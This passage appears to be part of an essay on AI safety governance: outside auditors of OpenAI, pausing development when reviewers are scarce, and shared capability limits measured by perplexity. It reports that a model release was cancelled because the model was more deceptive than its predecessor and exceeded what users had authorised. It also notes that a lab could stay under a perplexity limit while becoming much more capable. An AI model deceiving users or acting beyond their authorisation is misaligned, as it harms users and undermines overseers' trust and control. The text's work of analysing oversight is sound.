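These claims are specific enough to be wrong, as Coral asks of a safety argument. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi considers all four organisations good choices but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Outsiders have no product launch to lose if they find a flaw. But OpenAI chose them, so the scheme depends on a company that can recognise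 good critics and wants them.

Slowing development makes sense when reviewers are scarce. In the invented example, a six-week pause would let the reviewers examine about 30 more schemes, provided the agents didn't add thousands more to the backlog in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues suggest another way to save reviewers' time: have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, to check that nothing important was lost.

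Developers slowed down in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, while the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's tests had found that problem, so the company only had to be willing to act on the results. A pause helps much less if a company's tests look fine and its staff can't see what the tests are missing, unless the company uses the time to find or train people who can.

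A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its rivals. Coral points out that anyone who invents a fast and careful way to build something has also invented a faster careless way, since a rival can copy the method and leave out the care. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, OpenAI proposes to solve this with shared limits on capability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each limit, so careful companies would no longer fall behind.

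OpenAI would set the limits using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below the limit while its models became much more capable. Whoever writes the shared standard will need to consider how a laboratory in a hurry would get round it.
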